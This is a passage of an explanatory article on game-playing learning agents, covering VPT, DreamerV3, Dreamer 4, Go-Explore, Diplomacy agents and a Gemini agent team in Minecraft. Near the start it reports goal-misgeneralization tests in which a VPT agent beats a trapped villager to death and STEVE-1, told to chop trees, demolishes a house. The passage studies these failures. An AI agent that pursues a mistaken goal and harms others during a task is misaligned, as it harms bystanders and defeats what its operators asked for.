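The researchers ran two tests to see whether the agent was following a routine or pursuing the reward. In the first, the agent began with an iron pickaxe, facing a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond was worth about 20 times as much as a log, but the agent chose the tree in one trial and the ore in the other. In the second, it began with enough logs for a crafting table. In most episodes it used those logs and carried on, so it could usually skip a step it no longer needed. In one episode it threw the logs away and went to chop a tree, which seemed to show a fixed routine, but the researchers needed over 500 more episodes to see this again. They treat both tests as anecdotes.

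In their best-known test, Jucys and colleagues replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes, one of the game's peaceful characters, and used invisible barriers to keep him under the leaves. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which took around 20 blows. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Mistaken perception explains the behavior at least as well. The agent may have been trying to collect wood, as usual, and mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. Its network did not clearly distinguish the villager from the tree in one of the layers the researchers examined. In one episode, the agent attacked the villager and then opened its empty inventory, as it normally does after chopping. When villagers could move, they ran away and the agent left them alone. As with KataGo's rings, the behavior is harmful and confident, but explaining it doesn't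 require a goal other than the one the agent had in training.

The researchers also tried allowing an attack only when the agent gave it a probability of at least 99%. The agent then left the villager alone and made a wooden pickaxe, but got stuck when it tried to dig down through the grass.

### Training VPT for other tasks

Other researchers have trained VPT's cloned policies on new objectives. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* trained separate versions of the house-building model, each to obtain a single item in worlds where that item was nearby. In *LiFT* (2023), a language model proposed tasks, and a second model set the rewards by judging from video how well the agent was doing them. A policy that started from random weights learned nothing useful from these rewards, so *LiFT* started from VPT and kept the KL penalty.

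*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) adapts VPT to follow short written or visual instructions, without further reinforcement learning. The policy learned from stretches of recorded play. What the player had achieved by the end of each stretch served as the instruction, and the policy learned to imitate the actions that led there. STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, and its training cost $60 in computing.

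It is easier to see when an agent is off task if it has been given an instruction. Jucys and colleagues placed STEVE-1 in a village and told it to chop trees, but it ran to a house and spent several minutes tearing the house down.

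## Dreamer: finding diamonds with a learned model of the game

VPT needed tens of thousands of hours of human video before it could learn to find diamonds from rewards. DreamerV3, a program from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learned to find them without any human video. It learns a world model, which predicts what will happen in the game, and practices inside those predictions, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learns from recordings of people playing and never interacts with the real game during training.

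The researchers used the same DreamerV3 settings for over 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. They did not build it for Minecraft, and Hafner told Scientific American, in *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, that the diamond test was an afterthought.

### The world model, the critic and the actor

DreamerV3 trains three networks at the same time. The world model predicts what will follow each action, the critic is a value function, and the actor is the policy.

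At each step t, the world model compresses the picture xₜ into a short code zₜ and keeps a memory hₜ of what came before. It also guesses the code from memory alone, without the picture:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),  zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ),  ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

Here a is the action, "~" means "drawn at random from", and ẑ is the guess. From the memory and the code, the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the picture. Training on stored play reduces the loss

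L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred measures the errors in the predicted picture, reward and continuation. The other two terms measure the KL divergence between q and p, the code distributions with and without the picture. L_dyn improves the guess p, while L_rep makes the codes easier to guess. If L_rep were too strong, the encoder could make prediction trivial by discarding information, so L_rep has a tenth of the weight of L_dyn. Both terms stop having any effect once the divergence falls below 1.44 bits.

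DreamerV3's model, unlike MuZero's, learns to reconstruct pictures, which is useful when rewards are rare. Most steps in Minecraft bring no reward, but every step brings a new picture, so the model learns even from episodes without any reward. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on what its model learned from reconstructing pictures, and much less on what it learned from predicting rewards and values.

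Once the model can guess codes without pictures, it can run without the game. Starting from a stored situation, the actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and the two continue like this for 15 steps. The researchers call this imagination. The critic learns to predict the return R of each imagined step, calculated backwards from the end of the sequence:

R = r + γc[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

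where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v′ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and R′ is the return from the next step. After the last step, the critic's own estimate takes the place of R′. The discount factor γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95.

Training the actor then increases

[(R − v) / max(1, S)] · log π(a | s) + ηH

R − v is the action's advantage, H is the entropy of the action probabilities, and η is 0.0003. S is the spread of recent returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Dividing by S lets one value of η work for games with very different scores. But when returns are tiny, dividing by their spread would magnify random errors until they outweighed the entropy bonus. The formula therefore never divides by less than 1, so an actor that has found no rewards keeps trying different actions.

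When it plays the real game, DreamerV3 simply follows the actor and does not search ahead as AlphaZero and MuZero do.

### What imagined practice can and cannot do

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a learned model can turn each real step into any number of synthetic ones. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trains on each stored step about 32 times. If it imagines 15 steps each time, it gets 480 imagined steps for every real one. At that rate, a full run's 1,400 hours of play produce about 76 years of imagined play.

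Suppose the agent has smelted iron in only five episodes. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, uses each batch of play for a few updates and then discards it. DreamerV3 stores its last five million steps, or about 69 hours of play, so it can replay the moments before each success many times. Starting from those moments, its learned model can simulate walking past the furnace, smelting the ore or crafting something else. The actor learns which choice earns the reward without the agent having to mine more ore.

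Fifteen steps are only three-quarters of a second of play, so the critic has to carry information about rewards further back. Once it gives a high value to standing at a furnace with ore, an imagined sequence that ends there counts as a success even if it contains no reward, and the critic raises its estimate for the situation where the sequence began. For a reward one minute away, this takes a chain of about 80 sequences.

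None of this can begin until the agent has received the reward in the real game. The reward predictor learns from stored rewards, and Hafner and colleagues set its output weights to zero at the start so that it would not predict rewards before training on any. As long as the stored play contains no diamonds, the data never contradict a prediction that diamonds bring no reward. The model has also never been trained on what happens when diamond ore breaks. It might predict this correctly from its training on iron, but the stored play can't confirm it. Hafner and colleagues found the same limit in an early test of Dreamer 4, where a model trained without videos of the Nether, Minecraft's fiery underworld, predicted it poorly.

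The first diamond therefore has to come from real play. The actor repeats what it has learned until it reaches the last reward it knows, then tries different actions. The entropy bonus encourages this variety, and 1% of the actor's choices are completely random, but DreamerV3 gets no extra reward for visiting new places. It adds whatever the actor finds to the stored play, and the cycle starts again. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) uses a similar cycle, but its agent trains on both real and imagined sequences.

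### Making Minecraft easier to start

VPT used an ordinary player's keyboard and mouse controls. DreamerV3 used the simpler controls of the MineRL competition, which its developers modified further:

- The agent chooses from 25 actions, including single commands for crafting an item or equipping a tool.
- Blocks break within a few steps, so the agent doesn't have to hold down the attack button for seconds.
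- The jump key stays pressed for a fifth of a second, because the game sometimes missed shorter presses.
- Besides a 64 × 64 picture, the agent receives exact counts of the items it carries and the largest number of each it has held so far in the episode. It also receives its health, hunger and breath levels and the item it has equipped.

An episode lasts 30 minutes or until the player dies. The original competition software ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond, so the researchers removed that rule.

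Faster block breaking made the biggest difference to exploration. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an untrained agent with 25 actions would have about a 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ chance of choosing "attack" 400 times in a row, which they say is needed to break a block of wood. The 400 figure looks too high, since it amounts to 20 seconds, and Baker and colleagues give 60 steps for a log. But even with 60 steps, the chance is only about 10⁻⁸⁴. If a block breaks in three steps, the chance is 1 in 15,625, so an agent that spends time near trees will sometimes succeed by accident.

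The researchers argue that holding down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. This is reasonable, and they gave the algorithms they compared with DreamerV3 the same help. But with that help, DreamerV3 solved a different version of the problem from VPT. VPT learned from human videos how to hold down the button and use the menus, which DreamerV3 never had to learn.

### Twelve rewards and a rare diamond

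Hafner and colleagues give DreamerV3 a reward of +1 the first time it obtains any of 12 items in an episode. The items are a log, planks, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. They also subtract 0.01 for each heart of health the agent loses and add 0.01 for each heart it recovers. A player has ten hearts, so losing all of them subtracts a tenth of the reward for one item, although dying also ends the episode. The researchers did not test whether the health reward helps.

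Besides helping with exploration, each of these milestone rewards gives the agent a reason to take the next few steps toward a diamond. With γ at 0.997, a reward loses half its weight every 12 seconds, so a diamond ten minutes away is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ points. If the diamond were the only reward, even an agent that already knew the whole route would have practically no reason to chop the first tree.

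Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each and compared them with three established algorithms, none of which uses a world model (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, preprint, 2023).

| Algorithm | Average reward per episode at the end | Training runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
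| PPO | 5.1 | None |

The researchers tuned the learning rates and entropy bonuses of IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft but left DreamerV3 at its usual settings, so the tuning did not favor DreamerV3. Some of the other agents got as far as an iron pickaxe.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report on the web page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that Dreamer found its first diamond after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Scientific American gives about nine days of continuous play, but that is probably the computing time for a whole training run, which took 8.9 days on one graphics processor.

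By the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, so they contributed about 0.004 points to its average reward of 9.1. VPT's best agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its episodes, even though those episodes were a third as long and the controls were harder. But DreamerV3 needed far less computing power and no examples of human play. Hafner and colleagues compare their single processor with the 720 that VPT used for nine days. This comparison understates the computing power VPT used, because Baker and colleagues give that figure only for training the foundation model to imitate human play, before any reinforcement learning.

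### Whether the milestones are a hidden curriculum

Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 is, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch "without human data or curricula". But the list of milestones is arguably a form of human knowledge. Someone who knew Minecraft worked out which items a player needs before mining a diamond and attached a reward to each. The game has over 350 recipes, and the agent earns nothing for items that don't lead to diamonds. The fixed list can also act as a curriculum, because the agent cannot earn the reward for cobblestone until it has learned to make a wooden pickaxe. The agent also receives a record of the most it has held of each item, so it can tell which milestones it has reached.

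The researchers have good answers to part of this. By "curricula" they mean methods like the one OpenAI had used in Minecraft, which changes the tasks an agent practices as it improves. DreamerV3's rewards stayed the same throughout training. The list of rewards came from the MineRL competition and was not made specially for DreamerV3. It also leaves out a good deal. For example, an iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but only the first earns a reward, so the agent has to discover that it needs more. VPT's list rewarded all three.

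The paper's strongest evidence is its comparison of DreamerV3 with PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA. Those algorithms had the same milestones but never found a diamond, so the milestones alone do not explain DreamerV3's success.

But the comparison doesn't show that DreamerV3 could have succeeded without the list. The researchers report no run with a reward for the diamond alone, and with this discount factor such a run would almost certainly fail. Their claim is correct if "human data" means recordings of play and "curricula" means changing schedules of tasks. But DreamerV3 had human help in finding the route to a diamond, because people told it what to obtain along the way and it only had to learn how. Hafner was more careful in Scientific American, where he said the system improves "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do".

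### Dreamer 4: practicing inside recordings of human play

Letting a half-trained agent learn by trial and error is harmless in Minecraft but can be dangerous with a robot. Hafner and colleagues therefore had Dreamer 4 learn to find diamonds from recordings alone. They used 2,541 hours of play, including key presses and mouse movements, that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for VPT. The recordings included people finding diamonds, so Dreamer 4 didn't have to find one by chance before it could learn from the reward.

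In the first phase of training, a network with two billion parameters learns to predict video of the game from earlier frames and the player's actions. It produces each new frame by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. For training, the researchers mix a compressed real frame x₁ with noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

The network learns to recover x₁ from the mixture for values of τ between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean frame). It also learns to take large steps towards the clean frame, so it needs only four steps per frame instead of the 64 a standard method needs. As a result, it can generate 21 frames a second on one processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

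To test the model, a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. The best earlier model, Oasis, allowed five, partly because it tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. *Solaris* (2026) has since extended this kind of video model to multiplayer Minecraft.

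The second phase adds behavioral cloning. The researchers used events in the recordings to mark where players completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Given a task, the network learns to predict the player's next actions and whether the task has succeeded.

The model of the game does not receive the task as input, because a model given the task might learn to predict success too readily. The task can affect its predictions only through the agent's actions. The model also learns from a general sample of the recordings, while the cloned policy learns from stretches in which players completed a task. Training the model on those successes as well would have made it overestimate how often attempts succeed.

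In the third phase, the policy practices inside the model, starting from recorded situations, while the network judges whether each imagined attempt succeeds. Training reduces

L = 0.5 · mean₋[log π(a | s)] − 0.5 · mean₊[log π(a | s)] + 0.3 · mean[KL(π‖π₀)]

The first average covers the imagined steps that turned out worse than the value function predicted, and the second covers all the others. Training makes the actions in the first group less likely and those in the second more likely. The size of each advantage has no effect, so a task with large returns cannot dominate training.

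The last term is a KL penalty that holds the policy π close to the cloned policy π₀. AlphaStar's penalty had the two policies the other way round, KL(μ‖π), and grew without limit as the agent's probability of taking an action that people take approached zero. Dreamer 4's penalty mainly discourages actions that people rarely take. Abandoning an action that people choose 5% of the time adds only 0.05 to the divergence, but raising an action from 0.1% to 50% adds about 2.8. This suits an agent that cannot practise in the real game. The model's training data contains few examples of what happens after rare actions, so its predictions are least reliable there, and the policy might otherwise learn tricks that work only in imagination. Mathieu and colleagues had met a similar problem when they trained StarCraft agents on replays alone.

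### Results in the real game

The researchers tested the finished agents in 1,000 real 60-minute episodes. They also trained other agents by cloning alone. These started from random weights, the researchers' world model or Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
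|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloned on early-game video | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from random weights, no task prompts | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, no task prompts | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from random weights | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 obtained every item up to the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes. The last two rows show that imagined practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. It made almost no difference to the stone pickaxe, which the cloned agent could already make. This fits the idea that imagined practice makes successes already present in the data more frequent.

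Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven episodes, and the cloned agent found them in none. If the two agents were equally likely to find diamonds, the chance that all seven successes would be Dreamer 4's is 1 in 128. The improvement is therefore probably real, but Dreamer 4's true success rate could easily be half or twice the measured 0.7%.

### How much less data Dreamer 4 used

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap state in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* and on its web page that Dreamer 4 far outperforms VPT's cloned agent with 100 times less data. They count 270,000 hours of web video for VPT, which is 106 times Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours. Baker and colleagues did collect that much video, but they trained their policy on the roughly 70,000 hours that remained after filtering, so Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data.

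The comparison is uneven in other ways too. VPT's policy learned from actions that another network had inferred, whereas Dreamer 4 had the players' real key presses, sharper pictures and task prompts. VPT also did worse than in OpenAI's own tests, where Baker and colleagues reported that the foundation model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour. In the new test, it made a table in only 1.7% of hour-long episodes. The comparison also leaves out the reinforcement learning that enabled VPT to get diamonds.

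A fairer comparison is with the agent that Hafner and colleagues cloned from random weights without prompts. It made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes, while VPT's cloned agents never made one. This suggests that a smaller set of recordings with accurate actions can train a better agent than a much larger set with inferred ones, though the two agents' networks and image sizes also differed.

### The prompts that lead to the diamond

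During the test episodes, the researchers told Dreamer 4 what to do next through a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, each naming a task and how many times to do it. The sequence starts with 10 logs, 20 planks and a crafting table, continues through the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, and ends with mining diamonds for the rest of the episode.

The sequence contains a lot of knowledge about Minecraft. For example, it includes a new crafting table before each pickaxe, so it doesn't matter if the agent has left the old one behind. Prompts made a larger difference than imagined practice. Among agents cloned from the world model, prompts raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%.

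The agent still has to do all the work within each task, such as finding trees, using the menus and surviving underground. It also takes some necessary steps that are missing from the list, such as placing the furnace before smelting iron.

For most of an episode, then, only the researchers are aiming for a diamond. When the network is prompted to collect logs, nothing in its input indicates that the logs are for getting a diamond, and its training rewarded success at the current task. A different list made from the same 20 tasks would presumably lead the same network to a different result. Only the last prompt is for a diamond, and by then the agent usually just has to find one and mine it with the iron pickaxe it has made.

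The human recordings provide some direction even without prompts. Unprompted, the agent cloned from the world model made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes, because people tend to make one early in a game, but it almost never made an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge this gap by listing "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as a direction for future work.

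## Which win objectives needed prior help

AlphaZero learned from game results alone, while the other four agents had more help. The table compares the conditions under which each agent learned. "Even" means that two untrained agents playing each other are equally likely to win.

| | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent's chance of success | Even | Even | Even | Practically zero | Practically zero |
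| Opponent that improves with the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No opponent | No opponent |
| Decisions in one episode | About 80 in chess, 150 in Go | About 20,000 | About 1,600 | 12,000 | Up to 36,000 |
| Use of a simulator | Searches ahead with the exact rules | Only plays training games | Only plays training games | Only plays training games | Practices in a learned model |
| Main priors | Rules, board-shaped network | Shaped rewards, scripts | Human replays | Human video, milestone rewards | Milestone rewards, easier controls |
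| Effect of the priors | Human games gave a head start of a day at most | With match results as the only reward, a rating of 155; the champion version had 254 | Without replays, a rating of 149 instead of 1,540 | Without video, almost no reward | No reported run without the milestones |

These results suggest the hypothesis that a reward for winning is enough by itself if an untrained agent already wins about half its games and its opponent improves along with it. Otherwise, the agent would need other help to earn the reward.

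Self-play avoids two problems: an untrained agent learns nothing from losing every game to a strong opponent, and it soon stops learning from a weak opponent that never improves.

AlphaStar fits this pattern less well because it learned little without replays, even though self-play gave it even odds. One possible reason is that evenly matched players learn little from results if few of their games have a winner. Every game of Go has one, and in Dota 2 the creeps attack the enemy base without orders. A StarCraft II player has to destroy every enemy building, which two beginners may rarely manage. If only 1 match in 100 had a winner and the rest were draws, each result would carry about 0.09 bits of information instead of 1.

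### Slower or impossible

The five systems alone can't test the hypothesis because they differ in too many ways. Berner and colleagues give an average of about 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, while AlphaStar chooses among about 10²⁶ actions. AlphaStar may have needed replays because it had so many actions to explore, regardless of its odds of winning.

The training runs also differed in size. Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents used to test the effect of human data for only about a twentieth as many steps as AlphaStar's main agents. OpenAI's experiment that rewarded only match results was also much smaller than the run that produced OpenAI Five.

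An agent that fails without priors may be learning slowly or may never learn at all, depending largely on whether it has ever received the reward. Once an agent wins some games, training can make winning more likely, so more computing power brings more progress. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota agent still learned without shaped rewards, but about ten times more slowly.

Until an agent receives its first reward, it has no signal to learn from. If its chance of a reward is p per episode, it waits 1/p episodes on average, however long it has already played. For VPT's first log, a thousand times more computing power would reduce the wait from 3.7 billion years of random play to 3.7 million, which still makes learning from the reward alone impossible in practice.

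AlphaStar's run without replays falls between the cases that needed prior help and those that didn't. The agent learned something, but the run was too short to show how much it could have learned.

### Montezuma's Revenge: returning before exploring

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of rooms full of traps and enemies. The game does not adjust to the player's skill. The player earns the first points by collecting a golden key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to get it. DQN, an early DeepMind agent that learned many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

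The hypothesis predicts this failure, and having a simulator does not prevent it. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that UCT, a tree search from the same family as AlphaZero's, also scored 0. UCT looks ahead from the current position but keeps no record of the states its earlier searches visited. A planner that searched deeper scored 5,600 points but missed the rewards further on.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; revised version in *Nature*, 2021) describes a method that does much better without using human play or extra rewards. The researchers think that agents explore badly because they can lose track of promising places they have visited, or because their own random actions can stop them from getting back. For example, if the way back takes 100 correct actions, an agent acts at random 5% of the time, and any random action ruins the attempt, the agent gets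 back in only 0.6% of attempts.

Their method, Go-Explore, therefore keeps an archive of game states and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a state from the archive, favoring those that seem promising.
2. It restores the game to exactly that state, as a person would load a saved game.
3. It takes 100 random actions from there. It repeats the previous action 95% of the time, so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
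4. It assigns every state it meets to a cell, a group of similar states.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

In the earlier example of a twelve-item chain, each step succeeds one time in ten. An agent that can restart from the furthest step it has reached needs about ten tries per step, or about 120 in all, instead of 10¹². The search takes longer in practice because a real archive also contains many dead ends, but the agent no longer has to succeed at every step in a single run.

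The simplest version forms cells by turning the screen image gray and shrinking it until similar scenes look identical. If the images are too detailed, almost every frame becomes a new cell. If they are too coarse, different places fall into the same one. The program regularly tries new image sizes and numbers of gray levels on recent frames and keeps those with the highest value of

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

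where n is the number of cells, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. A perfectly even division into T cells scores 1, while one into 2T cells scores only 0.71.

The first phase produces recordings of fixed action sequences, which would fail if the game responded even slightly differently. In the second phase, the researchers train a policy to do as well as these recordings while the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. The recordings serve the same purpose as human demonstrations in other systems.

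The table gives mean scores for Montezuma's Revenge. An average human scores 4,753.

| Method | Knowledge of the game | How it returns to a state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | | | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | None | Loads a saved state | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore | Room, position, level and keys | Loads a saved state | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore | Room, position, level and keys | Plays its way back | 97,728 |

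The score in the third row beats the human world record of 1.2 million points. For that version of Go-Explore, people chose which facts about the game defined a cell and wrote small programs to read them from the screen. They also set the search to favor cells where the agent held more keys or had reached a higher level. This knowledge raised the score about fortyfold, but without it Go-Explore still scored nearly four times as much as the best earlier algorithm.

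The last row shows that Go-Explore can succeed without loading saved states. Instead, a policy learned to return to a chosen cell by following the best known route, and its score was still rising when training ended.

A simulated robot task tested whether Go-Explore's advantage came from its cells or from returning to them. The robot had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only if it succeeded. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, got no reward in a billion frames. Another method received extra rewards for reaching new cells, defined exactly as in Go-Explore. It also got no reward for the task, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore used to explore. Go-Explore found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves, and policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

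An agent that almost never succeeds by chance needs help, but that help doesn't have to come from human play or rewards for intermediate steps. Go-Explore returns to stored situations in the real game, so any new reward it finds there is genuine. DreamerV3 also practices from stored situations, but inside its own predictions.

### Diplomacy: strong among copies, weak among people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can attack a neighboring province or support another unit's attack, even if that unit belongs to a different player. In the no-press version, players cannot exchange messages, so they have to cooperate through their moves. If nobody wins, a player with C centers scores C² divided by the sum of all players'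 squared center counts.

An untrained agent that plays six copies of itself gets a seventh of the points on average, and its opponents improve as it does. The hypothesis therefore predicts that it can learn from results alone.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested this with DORA, an agent trained without human games or shaped rewards. On each turn, one network proposes sets of orders for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions that would follow. DORA then looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders. The first network is trained to predict the probabilities in that equilibrium and the second to predict its value, much as AlphaZero learns from its search.

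A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the networks could easily overlook a good one. In one position, an important attack would turn up only once in about a million random choices. DORA therefore takes the best orders it has found, changes those of a few neighboring units and keeps a change that improves the result. In a two-player version of the game, this raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023, while completely random alternatives raised it only to 956. The method uses some prior knowledge because it assumes that nearby units need coordinated orders.

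The two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, has the same map and rules as the full game. DORA played 26 games of it against leading human players, who could practice against DORA beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and 73% as France, the harder side. Its average score was 78% after a correction for luck. So a huge number of actions does not by itself make human data necessary. This result doesn't show whether StarCraft II needed human data, because DORA could calculate exactly what any set of orders would do, and a game of Diplomacy takes dozens of turns rather than thousands.

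DORA was superhuman, but like KataGo, it lost most of its games to an opponent trained specifically against it. That opponent won 86% of the games even when DORA searched for better orders during play.

The seven-player results were quite different. The DipNet network imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
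|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Against DipNet, DORA got more than an equal share of the points, but less than half as much as SearchBot did. Against six SearchBots, it got less than an equal share. But a SearchBot playing among DORAs did far worse, so DORA was not just a weak player. In the last two rows, two copies of DORA trained in the same way from different random starting points did badly when they played with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run had probably settled on its own way of cooperating.

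### Why duels avoid this problem

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, separately trained agents cannot be incompatible in this way, provided that both have reached an equilibrium. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when the players use strategies x and y. The second player's result is −u(x, y). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then

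u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′)

The first inequality holds because x is a best reply to y. The second holds because y′ is a best reply to x′, which means it makes the first player's result as low as possible. The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives

u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

so all of these values are equal. An agent that learned x in one training run therefore loses nothing when it meets an opponent that learned y′ in another. If a human opponent plays a strategy that belongs to no equilibrium, the agent does at least as well as before.

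This argument fails when agents cooperate. Suppose two allies can capture either a northern or a southern province, but only if one attacks it and the other supports that attack. Each earns 1 if they choose the same province and 0 otherwise. Either shared choice is an equilibrium, but an agent that has learned to go north earns nothing with a partner that has learned to go south. The second inequality fails because the partner's best reply raises the agent's result instead of lowering it.

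Seven-player Diplomacy is also zero-sum, since the scores always add up to 100%, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. Self-play can work well with more than two players, as it does in six-player poker, which is much more purely competitive than Diplomacy. Dota 2 has ten players but only two sides, and OpenAI Five's heroes learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, which were also their teammates in real matches.

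### Human data as a guide to conventions

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a successor called Diplodocus to keep its play close to that of people. Each player in its search tries to maximize

u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where u is the player's expected result, π is its policy, τ is a policy cloned from human games, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After many rounds of the search, the probability of an action a approaches

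π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and "∝" means "proportional to".

Suppose people choose north 90% of the time and south 10%. If the two are equally valuable, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the agent matches the human data and also chooses north 90% of the time. If south is worth 0.1 more, the agent chooses it about 23% of the time at λ = 0.1 and over 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.01. A small λ thus lets the agent keep human conventions that don't reduce its reward while abandoning human mistakes.

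Diplodocus models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, so its search draws their λ from a range of values. For its own moves, it uses the lowest value, except on the first turn. This makes its own play stronger while it still predicts fairly human play from the others.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous people. An equal share was again 14.3%.

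| Agent | Use of human data in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for moving away from human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same penalty, but sometimes much weaker | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to play well against imitations of people | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Their lead over DORA is more than two and a half times its standard error, but their lead over BRBot is smaller than one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

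Starting from networks trained on human games was not enough in Diplomacy. In a separate test against a mixture of agents, a version of DORA that started this way scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA itself and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. The agents trained without a KL penalty moved away from human play as training went on. AlphaStar and VPT also did much better with a KL penalty than with human data only at the start, because the penalty kept useful skills and strategies available until they could earn a reward. In Diplomacy, the penalty also preserves conventions that the agent needs to work with people.

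Diplomacy therefore adds a condition to the hypothesis. Equal odds and improving opponents were enough for DORA to become strong against copies of itself, but they guarantee strength against people only if the game has two sides with opposed interests. The information DORA lacked is not in the rules, so more self-play cannot be relied on to supply it. The researchers write that even with unlimited computing power, self-play does not guarantee strength against people in such games.

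### The Ender Dragon: a goal given in words

Many Minecraft players treat killing the Ender Dragon as the end of the game. The dragon lives in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, a player must make twelve Eyes of Ender from materials gathered in the Nether and from creatures called Endermen, then use them to find and open a portal in an underground stronghold. During the fight, ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon. An untrained agent is even less likely to complete all these steps than the much shorter series that leads to a diamond pickaxe.

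*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Their instructions stated the goal in one paragraph, with no advice on how to play. They received no rewards for items along the way.

Each agent controlled a player by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. Its commands include digging a block, crafting an item and walking to a point. After each program, the agent read a text report listing any errors and the player's position, health and inventory, then wrote the next program. The agents also exchanged messages and kept shared notes.

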